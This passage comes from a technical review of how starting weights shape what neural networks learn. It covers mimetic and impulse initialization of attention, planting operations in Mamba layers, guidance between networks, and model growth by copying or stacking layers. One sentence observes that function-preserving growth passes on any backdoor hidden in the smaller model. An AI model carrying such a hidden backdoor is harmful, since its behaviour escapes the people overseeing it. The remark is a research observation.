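| WikiText-103, 16-layer language model | 50 | 28.87 | 28.21 |

Imitating trained weights at initialization helped less when the ordinary network already performed better. On ImageNet, the gain was 4.1 points under a ResNet-style training recipe, which comes from work on convolutional networks, and about half a point under the DeiT recipe, which was developed specifically for vision transformers. Using a smaller batch size with the ResNet-style recipe raised the baseline to 70.28% and cut the gain to 2.8 points.

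Two later tests on ViT-Base, a much larger model, fit the same trend. *Procedural Core* (Shinnick, Internò and colleagues, 2026) trained it on ImageNet for 300 passes and reached 77.6% accuracy from the usual start and 79.5% from the mimetic one. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (Saratchandran and Lucey, 2026) had a stronger baseline of 80.3%, and the mimetic start reached 80.5%. It also reports gains of 0.1 points or none on four other vision transformers of similar size.

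The benefit was much greater on small datasets. When Saratchandran and Lucey trained ViT-Tiny from scratch, the initialization raised accuracy from 26.7% to 47.7% on pet photographs and from 64.5% to 71.6% on flower photographs. The initial pattern seems to provide something a vision transformer can also learn from plenty of images and a well-tuned training recipe. But a shortage of data can't fully explain the gain, because Trockman and Kolter found that it didn't grow steadily as they trained on smaller parts of CIFAR-10.

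The improvement in language modeling is small. When Saratchandran and Lucey tested a language model with 472 million weights, also on WikiText-103, perplexity fell from 44.2 to 43.8.

### Is it the imitation that helps?

The language result raises doubt about whether "mimetic" is an accurate name for the method. Trockman and Kolter found that the signs in GPT-2 are often the opposite of those in vision transformers, with negative diagonals in W_Q W_K^T and positive ones in W_V W_proj. Yet their language models used the signs from vision transformers, and giving W_V W_proj a positive diagonal, as in GPT-2, didn't improve them. In vision transformers, the diagonals fade in the deeper layers, and copying that didn't help either.

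MLP layers are another example. For their 2026 paper, Trockman and Kolter trained about 10,000 tiny image classifiers and measured how the MLP weights varied across them. The covariances formed stripes, as they would if whole rows or columns of a weight matrix shared a nonzero average. Adding a small constant to every weight in the first matrix, the change whose benefit shrank with longer training, produces similar stripes. In the same measurements, the two MLP matrices of a trained vision transformer were negatively correlated, but initializing the matrices with that correlation had no benefit.

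A pattern in trained weights may therefore be useful at the start of training, or it may only be a by-product of what the network learned. To find out, researchers have to initialize a network with the pattern and train it. Even if the pattern helps, its resemblance to trained weights may not be the reason. Saratchandran and Lucey propose an initialization that does not imitate trained weights. It aims for a low condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix stretches any direction, because gradient descent tends to be slow when this ratio is large. They draw W_Q and W_K independently, so their product has no systematic diagonal, but give each matrix perpendicular columns of equal length. W_V is a truncated identity matrix.

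This initialization matched the mimetic one on pet photographs, at 47.7%, and beat it by about a point on each of the five ImageNet models. Gains of this size therefore don't require a correlation between queries and keys. Better conditioning may also explain part of what mimetic initialization does, but it wouldn't explain why Trockman and Kolter's results depended so much on sinusoidal position embeddings.

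### Giving each head a neighbour to copy

In *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers*, Zheng, Li and Lucey (2024) chose the pattern for their initial weights more deliberately, deriving it from an argument about convolutions. The argument starts from the fact that an image network can do well with random convolution filters that never change. In their experiments, a convolutional network with 3-by-3 filters reached 91.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with trained filters and 90.72% with frozen random ones.

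Their explanation is that later layers can combine the filters they are given. Nine linearly independent 3-by-3 filters are enough to build any other 3-by-3 filter as a weighted sum. If the network has D channels, its filters are f by f, and its data vary along only k independent directions, then combining channels can replace learning the filters as long as

D ≥ k × f².

With 256 channels and 3-by-3 filters, this holds for k up to 28. The derivation leaves out the activation functions and normalization, but Zheng and colleagues could check its prediction. Filters whose weights are all 1 are identical, so they can't be combined into anything new, and accuracy with them was only 81.70%.

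The filters also don't need to be random. An impulse filter has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so it copies the value at one fixed offset, such as the patch directly above. Frozen impulse filters scored 90.68%, almost the same as random ones. Impulse filters suit attention especially well because softmax can put nearly all of a head's attention on one position but can't produce the negative weights of a random filter.

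The initialization assigns each head an offset and finds values of W_Q and W_K that make the head attend to the position at that offset. It finds them with 10,000 steps of gradient descent, using position embeddings in place of real input. This takes about five seconds and requires no images. Unlike mimetic initialization, it makes the heads in a layer attend to different offsets from the start of training.

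With the usual three heads, a layer can cover only three of the nine offsets in a 3-by-3 square. After 200 passes through CIFAR-100, the 100-category version of CIFAR, ViT-Tiny with three heads scored 66.50% from the usual start, 70.40% from the mimetic start and 68.81% from 3-by-3 impulses. In a wider model with 16 heads, the scores were 67.25%, 72.72% and 75.40%. Impulses beat the mimetic start only with 16 heads, which is consistent with the argument about independent filters. After 300 passes through ImageNet with a three-head ViT-Tiny, the mimetic and impulse starts were about level, at 74.3% and 74.2%, and the usual start scored 73.4%.

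An earlier version of the work, *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (Zheng, Li and Lucey, 2024), tested frozen attention in a modified transformer trained on CIFAR-10 without image augmentation. Its attention depended only on weights for each position, not on what the patches contained. With those weights frozen, accuracy was 77.81% with impulses, 61.76% with random weights and 61.24% with the mimetic pattern. This comparison puts mimetic initialization at a disadvantage, because the modified attention layers used no position embeddings and a plain diagonal would make each patch attend mainly to itself. Comparing frozen with trainable impulses is more informative. With so little data, the network did nearly three points worse, at 74.95%, when training could change the attention weights.

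### How much of pretraining is a good starting pattern?

Trockman and Kolter tested their idea that pretraining helps partly by arranging the weights in a useful way, not only by storing knowledge in them. They copied the attention weights and position embeddings of an ImageNet-trained ViT-Tiny into a new network and trained it on CIFAR-10. It reached 91.15% accuracy, slightly below the 91.38% reached with the formula, so the formula worked as well for the attention layers as copying pretrained weights.

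That comparison leaves out the rest of the pretrained network. Attention weights are trained together with particular MLP layers and patch embeddings, and they may lose much of their value without them. Saratchandran and Lucey report results for a fuller transfer, in which ViT-Tiny starts from weights selected from every part of a larger model trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 92.4% with the usual initialization, 93.6% with mimetic initialization and 96.6% with the selected weights. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 71.7%, 75.0% and 79.7%. If the training conditions were otherwise the same, mimetic initialization provided roughly 30% to 40% of the accuracy gain that the pretrained weights did.

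Another way to separate arrangement from knowledge is to train a network first on data unrelated to the task. Shinnick and colleagues compared mimetic initialization with a warm-up on strings of matched brackets. On ImageNet, ViT-Base scored 79.4% after the warm-up and 79.5% with mimetic initialization. Their own method, which trains a small model on brackets and expands its weights to fill the large one, scored 79.8%. These differences are within the variation between seeds, so in this setting mimetic initialization did as well as structure learned from brackets.

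The expanded weights also show that initialization can affect more than accuracy. Under DeiT-III, a stronger training recipe, they did not improve classification accuracy, which was 82.4% against 82.5% with the usual initialization. But when the researchers used the two trained networks' internal features to locate objects in photographs, the network that started from expanded weights located an object correctly in 7.7 percentage points more of the images, so the two networks had learned different features. For mimetic initialization itself, the only evidence of such a difference is visual. In ordinary vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the last layers spread the same information to every patch, and Trockman and Kolter saw this pattern less clearly in a network initialized with their formula.

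In language, the formula performs much worse. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) briefly trained language models on cellular automata before training them on text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that change state together, each according to its neighbours. Every training sequence came from a 12-by-12 grid with its own randomly generated rule, so the model had to work out the rule from earlier steps to predict the next one. This stage used 164 million tokens, about 2% of the number used in the text training that followed. The team then replaced the embeddings and output layer with new ones and trained the models on web pages.

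| Starting point for a model with 400 million weights | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|
| Random | 17.83 |
| Mimetic, best of several settings | 17.81 |
| First-order statistics of the automaton-trained weights | 17.77 |
| The automaton-trained weights themselves | 16.32 |

First-order statistics, which describe the weights one at a time and ignore how they relate to each other, recovered about 4% of the improvement, and mimetic initialization recovered about 1%. Trockman and Kolter designed mimetic initialization around images and sinusoidal position embeddings, whereas Lee and colleagues use models of the Llama family, which normally encode position by rotating the queries and keys. A formula made for such models might do better, but nobody has reported one that comes close to the automaton training.

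The contrast with vision probably arises because the two kinds of network need different starting points. For images, attending to nearby patches is a good first guess, and a diagonal matrix combined with position embeddings can express it. Much of the useful structure in text depends on content, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and checking what came after it. Attention heads that do this, called induction heads, need more than a similarity between a position and itself.

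Before training their models on text, Lee and colleagues looked for the first step of that operation in them. They showed each model a random sequence twice and counted the heads that, during the repeat, attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time. The automaton-trained models had 22 times as many such heads as randomly initialized ones. Resetting the attention weights also hurt later language learning more than resetting any other component. Neither result proves that these heads caused the improvement, but both suggest that automaton training left working operations in the weights, which a formula that imitates the weights' overall look doesn't provide.

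## Can a planted pattern make a chosen layer learn a chosen operation?

Researchers can pick an operation that a task needs, plant the attention pattern for it, train the network and then inspect what it learned. This is more direct than using a formula that copies the overall look of trained weights, which doesn't specify which operation each layer should learn. Researchers have mostly tried the direct approach on small artificial tasks, where they know what a good solution looks like.

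### Following a chain of assignments

One such task is LEGO (Learning Equality and Group Operations), which Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, introduced. (This is a different team from the one behind the anchor task.) The input is a shuffled list of assignments, such as

a = +1; d = −c; b = −a; c = +b

and the network has to give the value of every variable. Here a is 1, so b is −1, c is −1 and d is 1.

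The main experiments used chains of 12 variables and a 12-layer BERT. During training, the network received the answers for only the first six variables in each chain, and the test covered all 12. Starting from random weights, BERT learned the first six but did only slightly better than guessing on the seventh. A BERT pretrained on ordinary text learned much faster and got further along the chain. Replacing "=" and "−" with arbitrary tokens made no difference, so its advantage did not come from knowing what those symbols mean.

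Solving LEGO takes two kinds of information transfer, which the researchers call association and manipulation. Association connects the two occurrences of a variable, however far apart they are. Manipulation carries a value from the right side of an assignment to the left, which involves only nearby tokens. Pretrained BERT had attention heads with both patterns before it saw any LEGO problems.

To test whether such heads explain the advantage, Zhang and colleagues gave them to a BERT with random weights. They picked two heads at random in every layer and set a target attention pattern for each. The association head had to spread its attention equally over all other occurrences of the current token. The manipulation head had to put 40% of its attention on the current position, 20% on each neighbour and 10% on each position two steps away. They then trained the network on random tokens until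 the two heads in each layer matched their targets, which took far less time than pretraining. Finally, they removed the targets and trained the network on LEGO as usual.

The imitation recovered much of pretraining's advantage, although the researchers show this only as learning curves and give no percentage. On a harder version, with six possible operations instead of two signs, the imitation matched or beat pretraining, but no network got meaningfully beyond one extra variable.

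The planted heads also changed the order in which the network learned the chain. When BERT started from random weights and received all 12 answers, the last variable was among the first it got right. It was probably using a shortcut. The last variable is the only one that appears once, and its value is 1 if the list contains an even number of minus signs and −1 otherwise. This shortcut doesn't help with the variables in between. Adding the last variable's answer to a training set that covered only the first five made the network worse at the unseen ones. With planted heads, as with pretraining, the network no longer learned the last variable early. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the pretrained network learns the step-by-step solution before it can learn the shortcut.

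This is good evidence that a planted attention pattern can influence which solution a network finds. It can't show whether the chosen heads kept their roles, because the results for these networks are only accuracy curves and every layer received the same two patterns.

### Making a Mamba layer act like attention

Mamba, a family of state space models, allows a more precise test. A transformer keeps all earlier tokens available, so its memory use grows with the input. A state space model folds each new token into a memory of fixed size, so it takes fewer resources to run but is worse at repeating or looking up earlier tokens. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) suspected that part of this weakness came from training difficulties rather than memory size.

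At position i, a simplified Mamba layer updates its memory h and reads from it:

h_i = a_i h_{i−1} + v_i B_i

y_i = C_i · h_i

Here v_i is one entry of the token's vector x_i, and y_i is the output for that entry. The decay term a_i is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the old memory remains. The vector B_i = W_B x_i determines how the layer writes the token into memory, and C_i = W_C x_i determines what it reads out. Expanding the first equation shows how much an earlier position j contributes to the output at i:

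weight(i, j) = (a_{j+1} × … × a_i) × (C_i · B_j).

If the decay term is 0.9 at every step, the product over 50 steps is about 0.005, so the layer has almost forgotten the token. At 0.999 the product is 0.95. As the decay term approaches 1, the weight becomes

C_i · B_j = x_i^T W_C^T W_B x_j,

with the vectors written as columns. This has the same form as an attention score, with W_C in the role of the query matrix and W_B in the role of the key matrix. Because no softmax follows, researchers call the operation linear attention.

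The layer also needs a useful rule for which positions to attend to. Trockman and colleagues set W_C to the average of W_B and a fresh random matrix, which makes W_C^T W_B roughly proportional to the identity. Each position then gives more weight to positions with similar vectors, as with the query-key diagonal in vision transformers.

Suppose the network has to copy "k q m" and has just written "k". If earlier layers have added the same position tag to this "k" and to the "q" in the original string, their vectors are similar, so the layer retrieves "q", the next letter to write. The initialization makes the layer match similar vectors, but the earlier layers still have to learn to add the tags.

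In a small four-layer Mamba, this start produced reasonably accurate copying of strings twice the training length within a few hundred steps. Earlier work had reported tens of thousands of steps. To find out which changes mattered, Trockman and colleagues tested four of them in all sixteen on-off combinations:

- a decay term near 1
- a step size near 1 (the step size is another factor that scales what the layer writes to memory)
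- W_C aligned with W_B
- a short convolution, which comes before the memory update, that starts by passing its input through unchanged.

They used 24-layer models, trained them to copy 50-character strings with ten random seeds, and tested them on 100 and 300 characters.

In Mamba 1, only the decay term had a large effect. Aligning the matrices barely helped, and the convolution change hurt somewhat. In Mamba 2, the decay term and the alignment each helped, and they worked better together. Adding the convolution change improved the results again, and many of these models reached 100% accuracy. The benefit of combining all three was clearest at 300 characters. Trockman and colleagues attribute the difference between the two architectures to Mamba 2's multiple heads and its lack of extra linear layers after the convolution.

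The results support their suspicion about training. With the planted pattern, a Mamba 2 with a memory of 32 numbers per channel copied about as well as one with 512 and the usual initialization. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a1 b2 c3" and must then give a key's value. A two-layer Mamba 2 with the usual initialization failed at this task on sequences of about 900 tokens, but with the planted pattern it handled 1,800 or more. The fixed memory still limited the models, and none copied strings very much longer than those in its training data.

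### One layer out of eight

Trockman and colleagues also planted the pattern in a single layer. As a reference, they first built an eight-layer Mamba whose fourth layer was an ordinary attention head. This network copied perfectly at lengths 50 and 100, and the head learned to look back at the next character to copy. They then planted the pattern in layer 4 of an eight-layer network made only of Mamba layers and trained the network on copying, copying in reverse, associative recall and sorting.

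After training, layer 4 distributed its weight much as the attention head in the same position had. The resemblance was clear for both kinds of copying and weaker for recall, although in recall the layer looked better able to look up a key than ordinary Mamba layers did. In sorting, the overall structure matched, but its meaning was unclear. The researchers judged all this by eye, from maps averaged over the layer's channels.

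Training had also developed the planted operation further. Replacing layer 4 with plain linear attention of the same size made the network copy slightly less well. Doubling the Mamba layer's memory substantially improved copying of longer strings, while making the linear attention 32 times wider barely helped.

This is the most direct evidence so far that planting a pattern in a particular layer can lead that layer to learn a particular operation. The best support comes from reverse copying, where both networks learned the 50-character training strings, but the ordinary Mamba failed on longer ones and the planted network did better. The two had apparently found different solutions. Forward copying is weaker evidence because the planted network solved the task while the ordinary one failed even at the training length.

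This test planted the pattern only in layer 4. Planting it in layer 2 or layer 6 and finding the operation there instead would be stronger evidence that the designer can choose which layer learns the operation. Removing the trained layer's long-range weights and measuring the loss of accuracy would show more directly whether the network depends on them.

The task also strongly rewards the planted operation. Copying a long string requires some way to look back, so training was likely to keep and sharpen the pattern. Mamba models develop something similar during ordinary pretraining. Trockman and colleagues took a 48-layer Mamba pretrained on text and built a series of 12-layer networks, each with all 12 layers initialized from a single pretrained layer. Some pretrained layers were much better starting points for learning to copy than others. One of the best, layer 31, had decay terms near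 1 and correlated W_C and W_B, as in the formula.

None of these experiments shows that a planted operation would remain after training if it were not useful for the task. The models were also small, the tasks were artificial, and most training runs lasted 5,000 steps and took an hour or less. Mimetic initialization made almost no difference in Lee and colleagues' larger language models, though that initialization did not target a specific operation.

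### When a planted pattern displaces another

A planted pattern can also lead a network to learn less of an operation it would ordinarily acquire. In vision transformers, the late layers usually learn to spread information to every patch, which Trockman and Kolter call broadcasting. They chose not to imitate broadcasting in their initialization formula, so the last layers started with the same local bias as the others, and the network showed less broadcasting after training.

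The late layers may have kept some of their initial preference for nearby patches, or the earlier layers may have changed so much that the network needed less broadcasting. The published attention maps, which come from a single batch of images, aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The reduced broadcasting evidently did no harm, since the mimetic start improved accuracy in all of the ImageNet comparisons. Broadcasting may therefore be one of several ways to finish the computation, and a starting pattern has more influence over what a network learns when there are several ways that work.

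### Borrowing structure from another network

All the methods so far require the designer to know which pattern to plant. Guidance, a method from MIT, takes the structure from a second network. Subramaniam, Mayo and colleagues (2024), in *Training the Untrainable*, pair a target network, which they want to train, with a guide whose weights never change. Both process the same inputs, and the target minimizes

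task loss + sum over paired layers of (1 − CKA).

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs in a batch two layers represent as similar. For each layer, it computes the dot product between the activations for every pair of inputs and arranges the results in a table. It then centers both tables and scores how well they match from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means the centered tables are identical up to an overall scale. Rotating a layer's activations leaves the dot products unchanged, so guidance controls which inputs a layer represents as similar but not which neurons or directions it uses to represent them.

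The guide can be a different type of network, and it doesn't need any training. The table gives accuracy on several tasks. For images, an answer counts as correct if the right category is among the network's top five guesses.

| Target and task | Guide | No guide | Trained guide | Untrained guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 50 layers, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 1.7% | 7.5% | 13.1% |
| Fully connected, 3 wide layers, ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 34.1% | 43.0% | 39.5% |
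| Convolutional, no skip connections, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 70.0% | 78.9% | 68.2% |
| Recurrent network, copying | Transformer | 14.4% | 23.3% | 42.6% |
| Transformer, parity of a bit string | Recurrent network | 72.0% | 78.5% | 70.4% |

An untrained guide has not been trained on the task, so any structure it transfers comes from its architecture. In the copying test, the untrained transformer scored about 1%, yet it improved the recurrent network far more than a trained transformer did. Subramaniam and colleagues suggest that random activations are easier to match. Untrained guides did not help in the third and fifth rows, and the deep fully connected network still classified images very poorly with either guide.

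Some evidence suggests that the choice of guide affects the solution a network learns as well as its accuracy. The researchers guided one fully connected network with a ResNet and another with a vision transformer, then measured how often the two networks were right or wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies would predict. The overlap was about the same as that between the two guides. This evidence is indirect, because two pairs of networks can have equal overlap without each guided network resembling its own guide.

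Another test weakens the idea that the target copies specific operations. The researchers gave the guide random noise while the target received real images. The target still avoided the severe overfitting it showed without a guide, though it was less accurate than under normal guidance. They interpret this as the transfer of a general bias. It also suggests that some of the benefit comes from a constraint on the activations that has little to do with how the guide processes any particular image.

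### Is brief guidance enough?

Guidance throughout training is a penalty rather than an initialization. To test whether it must continue, Subramaniam and colleagues removed the guide from the deep fully connected network after 150 steps, and the network still did not overfit. However, the network was also training on the task during those 150 steps, so they did more than set the starting weights.

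MIT EECS's *Guided learning lets “untrainable” neural networks realize their potential* describes a later version of the experiment, in which the researchers aligned the network with its guide for a few steps on random noise before training it on the real problem. The network then remained stable and reached a lower training loss than usual. Brief guidance can therefore act as an initialization, at least for preventing overfitting. This result is modest, because a network can avoid overfitting without keeping any particular operation from the guide.

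Longer alignment before training can have a much larger effect. *Network of Theseus (Like the ship)* (Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues, 2025) replaces a guide network's layers one at a time with layers of another type. After each replacement, it trains all the new layers to match the guide's activations. Once every layer has been replaced, it trains the new network normally. A fully connected network made this way from a ResNet-18 with 69.7% accuracy on ImageNet reached 62.1%. The same fully connected design reached 40.0% without the alignment, with the same total computation. These figures count only the network's first guess, so they are not comparable with the top-five scores in the table.

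The ResNet in that conversion was already trained, so the new network may have inherited knowledge of the images as well as a useful way of processing them. Subramaniam and colleagues report comparable performance from untrained guides, which suggests that the architecture is an important source of the benefit. But the alignment uses real images and takes up a substantial part of the training, whereas a few steps on noise kept the earlier network stable. The alignment also specifies what every layer should represent but not the operation that produces it, while the Mamba experiment began with a known operation and a chosen place for it.

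## What does a large network inherit from a smaller one it is started from?

Guidance trains one network to resemble another. Model growth is more direct, because it builds a large network's starting weights from those of a smaller trained network. The designer doesn't need to know which circuits the small network contains, since copying the weights copies the circuits too. Most researchers use growth to save computation, because the early part of training takes less of it in a small network. The copied weights may also influence what the large network later learns, and the evidence for that depends on which weights are copied and where they are placed.

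### Widening a layer by copying neurons

Net2Net, which Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens introduced in 2016, widens a layer by duplicating its neurons. Suppose a neuron's output is h and its outgoing weight is 0.6, so the next neuron receives 0.6h from it. Net2Net adds a second neuron with the same incoming weights, whose output is therefore also h, and splits the outgoing weight into 0.3 and 0.3. The next neuron now receives

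0.3h + 0.3h = 0.6h,

exactly as before. This works with any activation function, because both neurons compute the same h. With m copies, each gets 1/m of the original outgoing weight.

A growth step is function-preserving if the larger network computes exactly what the smaller one did. The larger network then starts with everything the smaller one could do, including any backdoor hidden in it.

Exact copies of a neuron get equal gradients, so they stay identical during training, just like neurons in a layer of constant weights. Splitting the original outgoing weight unevenly, such as 0.6 into 0.4 and 0.2, preserves the network's output and gives the copies different gradients under plain gradient descent, because the gradient on a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to its outgoing weight. Adding a little random noise also makes the copies diverge, but it changes the output slightly.

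Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, tested how much noise to add when copying experts to enlarge a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The team doubled both the number of experts and the number that the router picks. Noise with 1% of the original weights' standard deviation left the loss about the same as exact copying did, but raised average accuracy on other tests by about 1%. Too much noise appeared to be harmful, and new experts with random weights did much worse. The new experts evidently benefited both from the weights they inherited and from being slightly different from the originals.

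Exact copying can still be the better choice for a short run. Unlu (2026), in *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth*, doubled the width of an 8.5-million-parameter model trained on simple stories. One version used exact copies. Another placed the small network in half of the larger one and left the other half inactive at first, which also preserves the output. Exact copies did best over 16 further training steps, and also over 128 steps when the data were shuffled and training used dropout, which switches off random units. Without shuffling or dropout, the version without copies did best in all three 128-step comparisons. Dropout could explain the difference, because it can switch off one copy and leave the other on, but Unlu did not test it separately from shuffling. Both run lengths are a tiny fraction of normal training.

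### Adding layers that do nothing at first

A transformer layer adds its result to the residual stream, so a layer that adds zero acts as an identity layer: the stream passes through it unchanged. Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, describes two ways to insert such a layer. One multiplies the layer's contribution B(x) by a number α, called a gate, that starts at zero:

x + αB(x), with α = 0.

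The other omits the gate and sets the layer's output weights to zero. In a network without a residual stream, the inserted layer's weights must form an identity matrix. This works with ReLU because applying ReLU a second time changes nothing.

A silent layer can still learn, for the same reason as in the earlier two-weight example. Its contribution is a product, and a factor of zero still receives a gradient as long as the other factor isn't zero. If the gate starts at zero, it changes first, and the weights behind it start learning once it is no longer zero. If the gate and the output weights both started at zero, neither would ever change.

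Lok used both methods to grow a 12-layer model with 253 million parameters to 48 layers and 857 million parameters. To measure what growth had added, Lok counted the independent ways small changes to the new layers' gates could alter the model's outputs. When the gates started at zero, there were 36, one for each new layer, and all 36 remained after training on other kinds of text. When the output weights started at zero instead, the count rose from 0 to 36 during training.

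The small model's abilities were less durable. Although Lok froze the original weights and trained only the new layers on books, perplexity on the Wikipedia text that the small model had learned from rose from 25.9 to more than 90. "Function-preserving" therefore describes the network only at the moment of growth. All of Lok's models came from one base model, so it is unclear how general the exact counts are.

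### Stacking layers and learning how to grow

Stacking repeats the trained layers in order, so a network with layers 1 to n becomes 1, …, n, 1, …, n. This does not exactly preserve the smaller network's function, because the second copy of layer 1 receives the output of layer n but was trained on inputs close to the embeddings. The loss therefore rises at first, but every new layer starts with trained weights.

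Another option is to repeat each layer in place, giving the order 1, 1, 2, 2, and so on. Wang and colleagues compared the two methods on a mixture-of-experts model that they grew from 3 to 6 billion parameters at various points in its training. The methods performed similarly when the small model was grown before it had trained on about 20 tokens per active parameter. (Active parameters are the ones used for a given token, and 20 tokens for each is a common estimate of the best balance between model size and data.) When the model was grown later than that, repeating layers in place did better.

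Wang and colleagues' explanation is that layers become more specialized as training continues. In a well-trained model, the average size of the weights rises steadily through most of the layers. Stacking puts an early layer straight after the last one. In their 20-layer model, the average fell from 0.0356 to 0.0323 at that point, a drop about ten times the usual difference between neighbouring layers. Another 16,000 training steps repaired most of this, shrinking the drop to 0.0006, but Wang and colleagues argue that the repair uses up part of the training budget.

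LiGO, short for Linear Growth Operator, learns how to enlarge the weights. To widen a layer, it computes

W_large = A W_small Bᵀ,

where A and B are matrices that it learns. To add depth, it makes each new layer a weighted mixture of the widened old ones. A completely general linear map from a 512 × 512 matrix to a 1,024 × 1,024 one would have about 275 billion coefficients, whereas A and B together have about a million. Net2Net's copying corresponds to particular fixed choices of A and B. A few training steps fit the map, and ordinary training then begins from the enlarged weights. LiGO does not guarantee that the larger network computes the same function.

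A large network may not need to preserve the small network's exact function to benefit from its weights. In *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026) widened language models by multiplying the old weights by 0.4, filling the new positions with zeros and adding random noise to both. This disrupts the small model's outputs, but the larger model recovered the small one's loss within a few steps. In language models of up to 610 million parameters, it then learned faster than with Net2Net and reached a lower final loss.

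### Growth in large models

The best-documented use of stacking in a large commercial model is in the *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) from the Chinese company Meituan. LongCat-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model with 560 billion parameters, about 27 billion of them active for a typical token. Its developers first trained a 14-layer version from random weights on tens of billions of tokens. They then stacked two copies to make the full 28 layers and continued training, using more than 20 trillion tokens in all. The 14-layer model was trained on well under 1% of the tokens, so stacking served as an initialization for almost the whole run.

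Meituan consistently saw the loss rise after stacking, then fall faster and end lower than in training from random weights. Its published comparison uses a smaller model with 6 billion active parameters. The 560-billion-parameter model has no random-start version for comparison, so the size of the benefit there is unknown. Meituan also found signs that training the small model for too long before stacking makes the large one learn less from each token.

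*Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, June 2026) describes a longer chain of growth steps, each trained on a single machine with eight GPUs. Shravan started with a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, with 1.78 billion parameters. He converted it into a mixture-of-experts model with 5 billion parameters, then deepened that from 8 layers to 20, which gave 9 billion. In the last step, he made 23 variants of each of the 20 experts in a layer, which gave 460 experts per layer and 118.67 billion parameters in total, about 5% of them active for each token. The report contains no benchmark scores and no comparison with a model trained from scratch. It is evidence that the chain is feasible, and its account of what went wrong is useful for anyone trying to build structure into starting weights.

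One failure left part of the large model with random weights without anyone noticing. The conversion program had saved the enlarged weights under names the new model didn't use, and the loading software skipped them without reporting an error. The file size and parameter count looked right, and training began normally. The only sign was a loss of about 2.95 at the first step, compared with about 2.55 for the correctly loaded model. Shravan afterwards required every weight in the new model to match a saved one before training could start.

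Copied experts can also go unused. The router can hardly distinguish variants of the same expert, so it tends to pick one and leave the others untrained. According to session notes on a version that Shravan did not release, the number of unused experts rose from 27 to 168 out of 460 within a few hundred steps. Picking experts partly at random during early training kept all of them in use. The released model, which started with half of each copied expert's internal neurons reset, also concentrated its early routing on some experts.

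Choosing the order of the copied layers involved more guesswork. Shravan arranged the 20 layers as 1–8, 1–4, 1–8, so that the network ended on layer 8, whose output the final matrix had been trained on. An arrangement that ended on layer 4 had a slightly lower loss after a short trial, 3.66 against 3.74. Shravan still chose the first arrangement, on the principle that the connection between layer 8 and the final matrix was worth preserving. Without a longer trial of both, we can't tell which was better.

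### When does growth pay?

A well-trained small model gives the large one a better start, but the large model may then improve more slowly. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured both effects in more than 450 training runs, with base models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters. Some runs continued training the same model on new data, and others first enlarged it by stacking or widening. If D₁ is the number of tokens before the change and D₂ the number after it, the final loss closely followed

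L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E.

A, E and the α values are positive constants fitted to the results, and E is the loss that would remain no matter how long training lasted. The factor D₁^(−α₁) represents the better start. The term α₃ log D₁ represents the slower learning because it weakens the effect of every later token, and each tenfold increase in D₁ weakens that effect by the same amount.

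According to this formula, extra training of the small model lowers the final loss as long as log D₂ is less than α₁/α₃. If the grown model is trained on more tokens than that, the extra training raises the final loss. Liew and Kato could not confirm this reversal. They trained grown versions of their smallest model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but by then random variation was as large as the differences they were looking for.

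Liew and Kato found a limit on the benefit of growth itself. When they stacked a model with 0.5 billion parameters to make one with 1 billion, the grown model was better at first, but a model of the same size trained from scratch eventually overtook it. This happened even though they counted only the tokens used after growth, which favored the grown model by leaving out the tokens used to train the small one.

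Wang and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion for a fixed amount of additional computing. The longer they trained the small model before growing it, the better the large one performed. In their biggest experiment, they grew a mixture-of-experts model from 17 to 70 billion parameters using a trillion-token dataset. Its average accuracy was 10.6% higher than that of a model trained from scratch with the same additional computing. This is compatible with Liew and Kato's formula if the additional training was short enough for the better start to outweigh the slower learning. When Wang and colleagues also counted the computing used to train the small model, growth was only comparable to training from scratch or slightly better.

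The benefit also depends on how much larger the new network is. Mallik and colleagues widened language models to up to 1.2 billion parameters and trained them on 10, 20 or 30 tokens per parameter. For a given base model, they found a limit on growth beyond which starting from scratch worked at least as well. They suggest this is because the copied weights make up a smaller part of a much larger network, so its starting point is closer to a random one. Doubling the parameter count was the most reliable choice. The gains were clearest at 20 tokens per parameter or fewer and shrank with longer training.

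Many current models are trained for far longer than this. LongCat-Flash was trained on 20 trillion tokens, about 36 per parameter and more than 700 per active parameter. The small model it was grown from had been trained only briefly, which should reduce the slowdown that Liew and Kato measured. But these studies make it doubtful that an early advantage would last through such long training. Growth is most clearly worthwhile when a suitable small model already exists and the remaining training is fairly short.

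### Does growth change the mechanism?

Saunshi, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, found that a grown model and an ordinary one with the same loss can differ in their abilities, which suggests that growth does more than save computing. Their method, MIDAS (for "middle gradual stacking"), starts with a shallow network and repeatedly inserts a copy of its middle block of layers. A 24-layer model, for example, grows in six stages from 4 layers to 24.

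The compute saved depends on how long each stage lasts. In one schedule, the number of steps in stage i is proportional to i², so the last stage takes 36 of every 91 steps. If the compute per step is proportional to the network's depth, the whole run uses about 81% of the usual compute, making it 1.24 times as fast. If the number of steps is proportional to i instead, the run is 1.39 times as fast. The table compares ordinary models with MIDAS models trained on the same data using the first schedule. The last three columns are average test scores.

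| Model | Loss | Questions from memory | Questions about a given text | Maths word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary | 1.996 | 13.2 | 33.3 | 23.5 |
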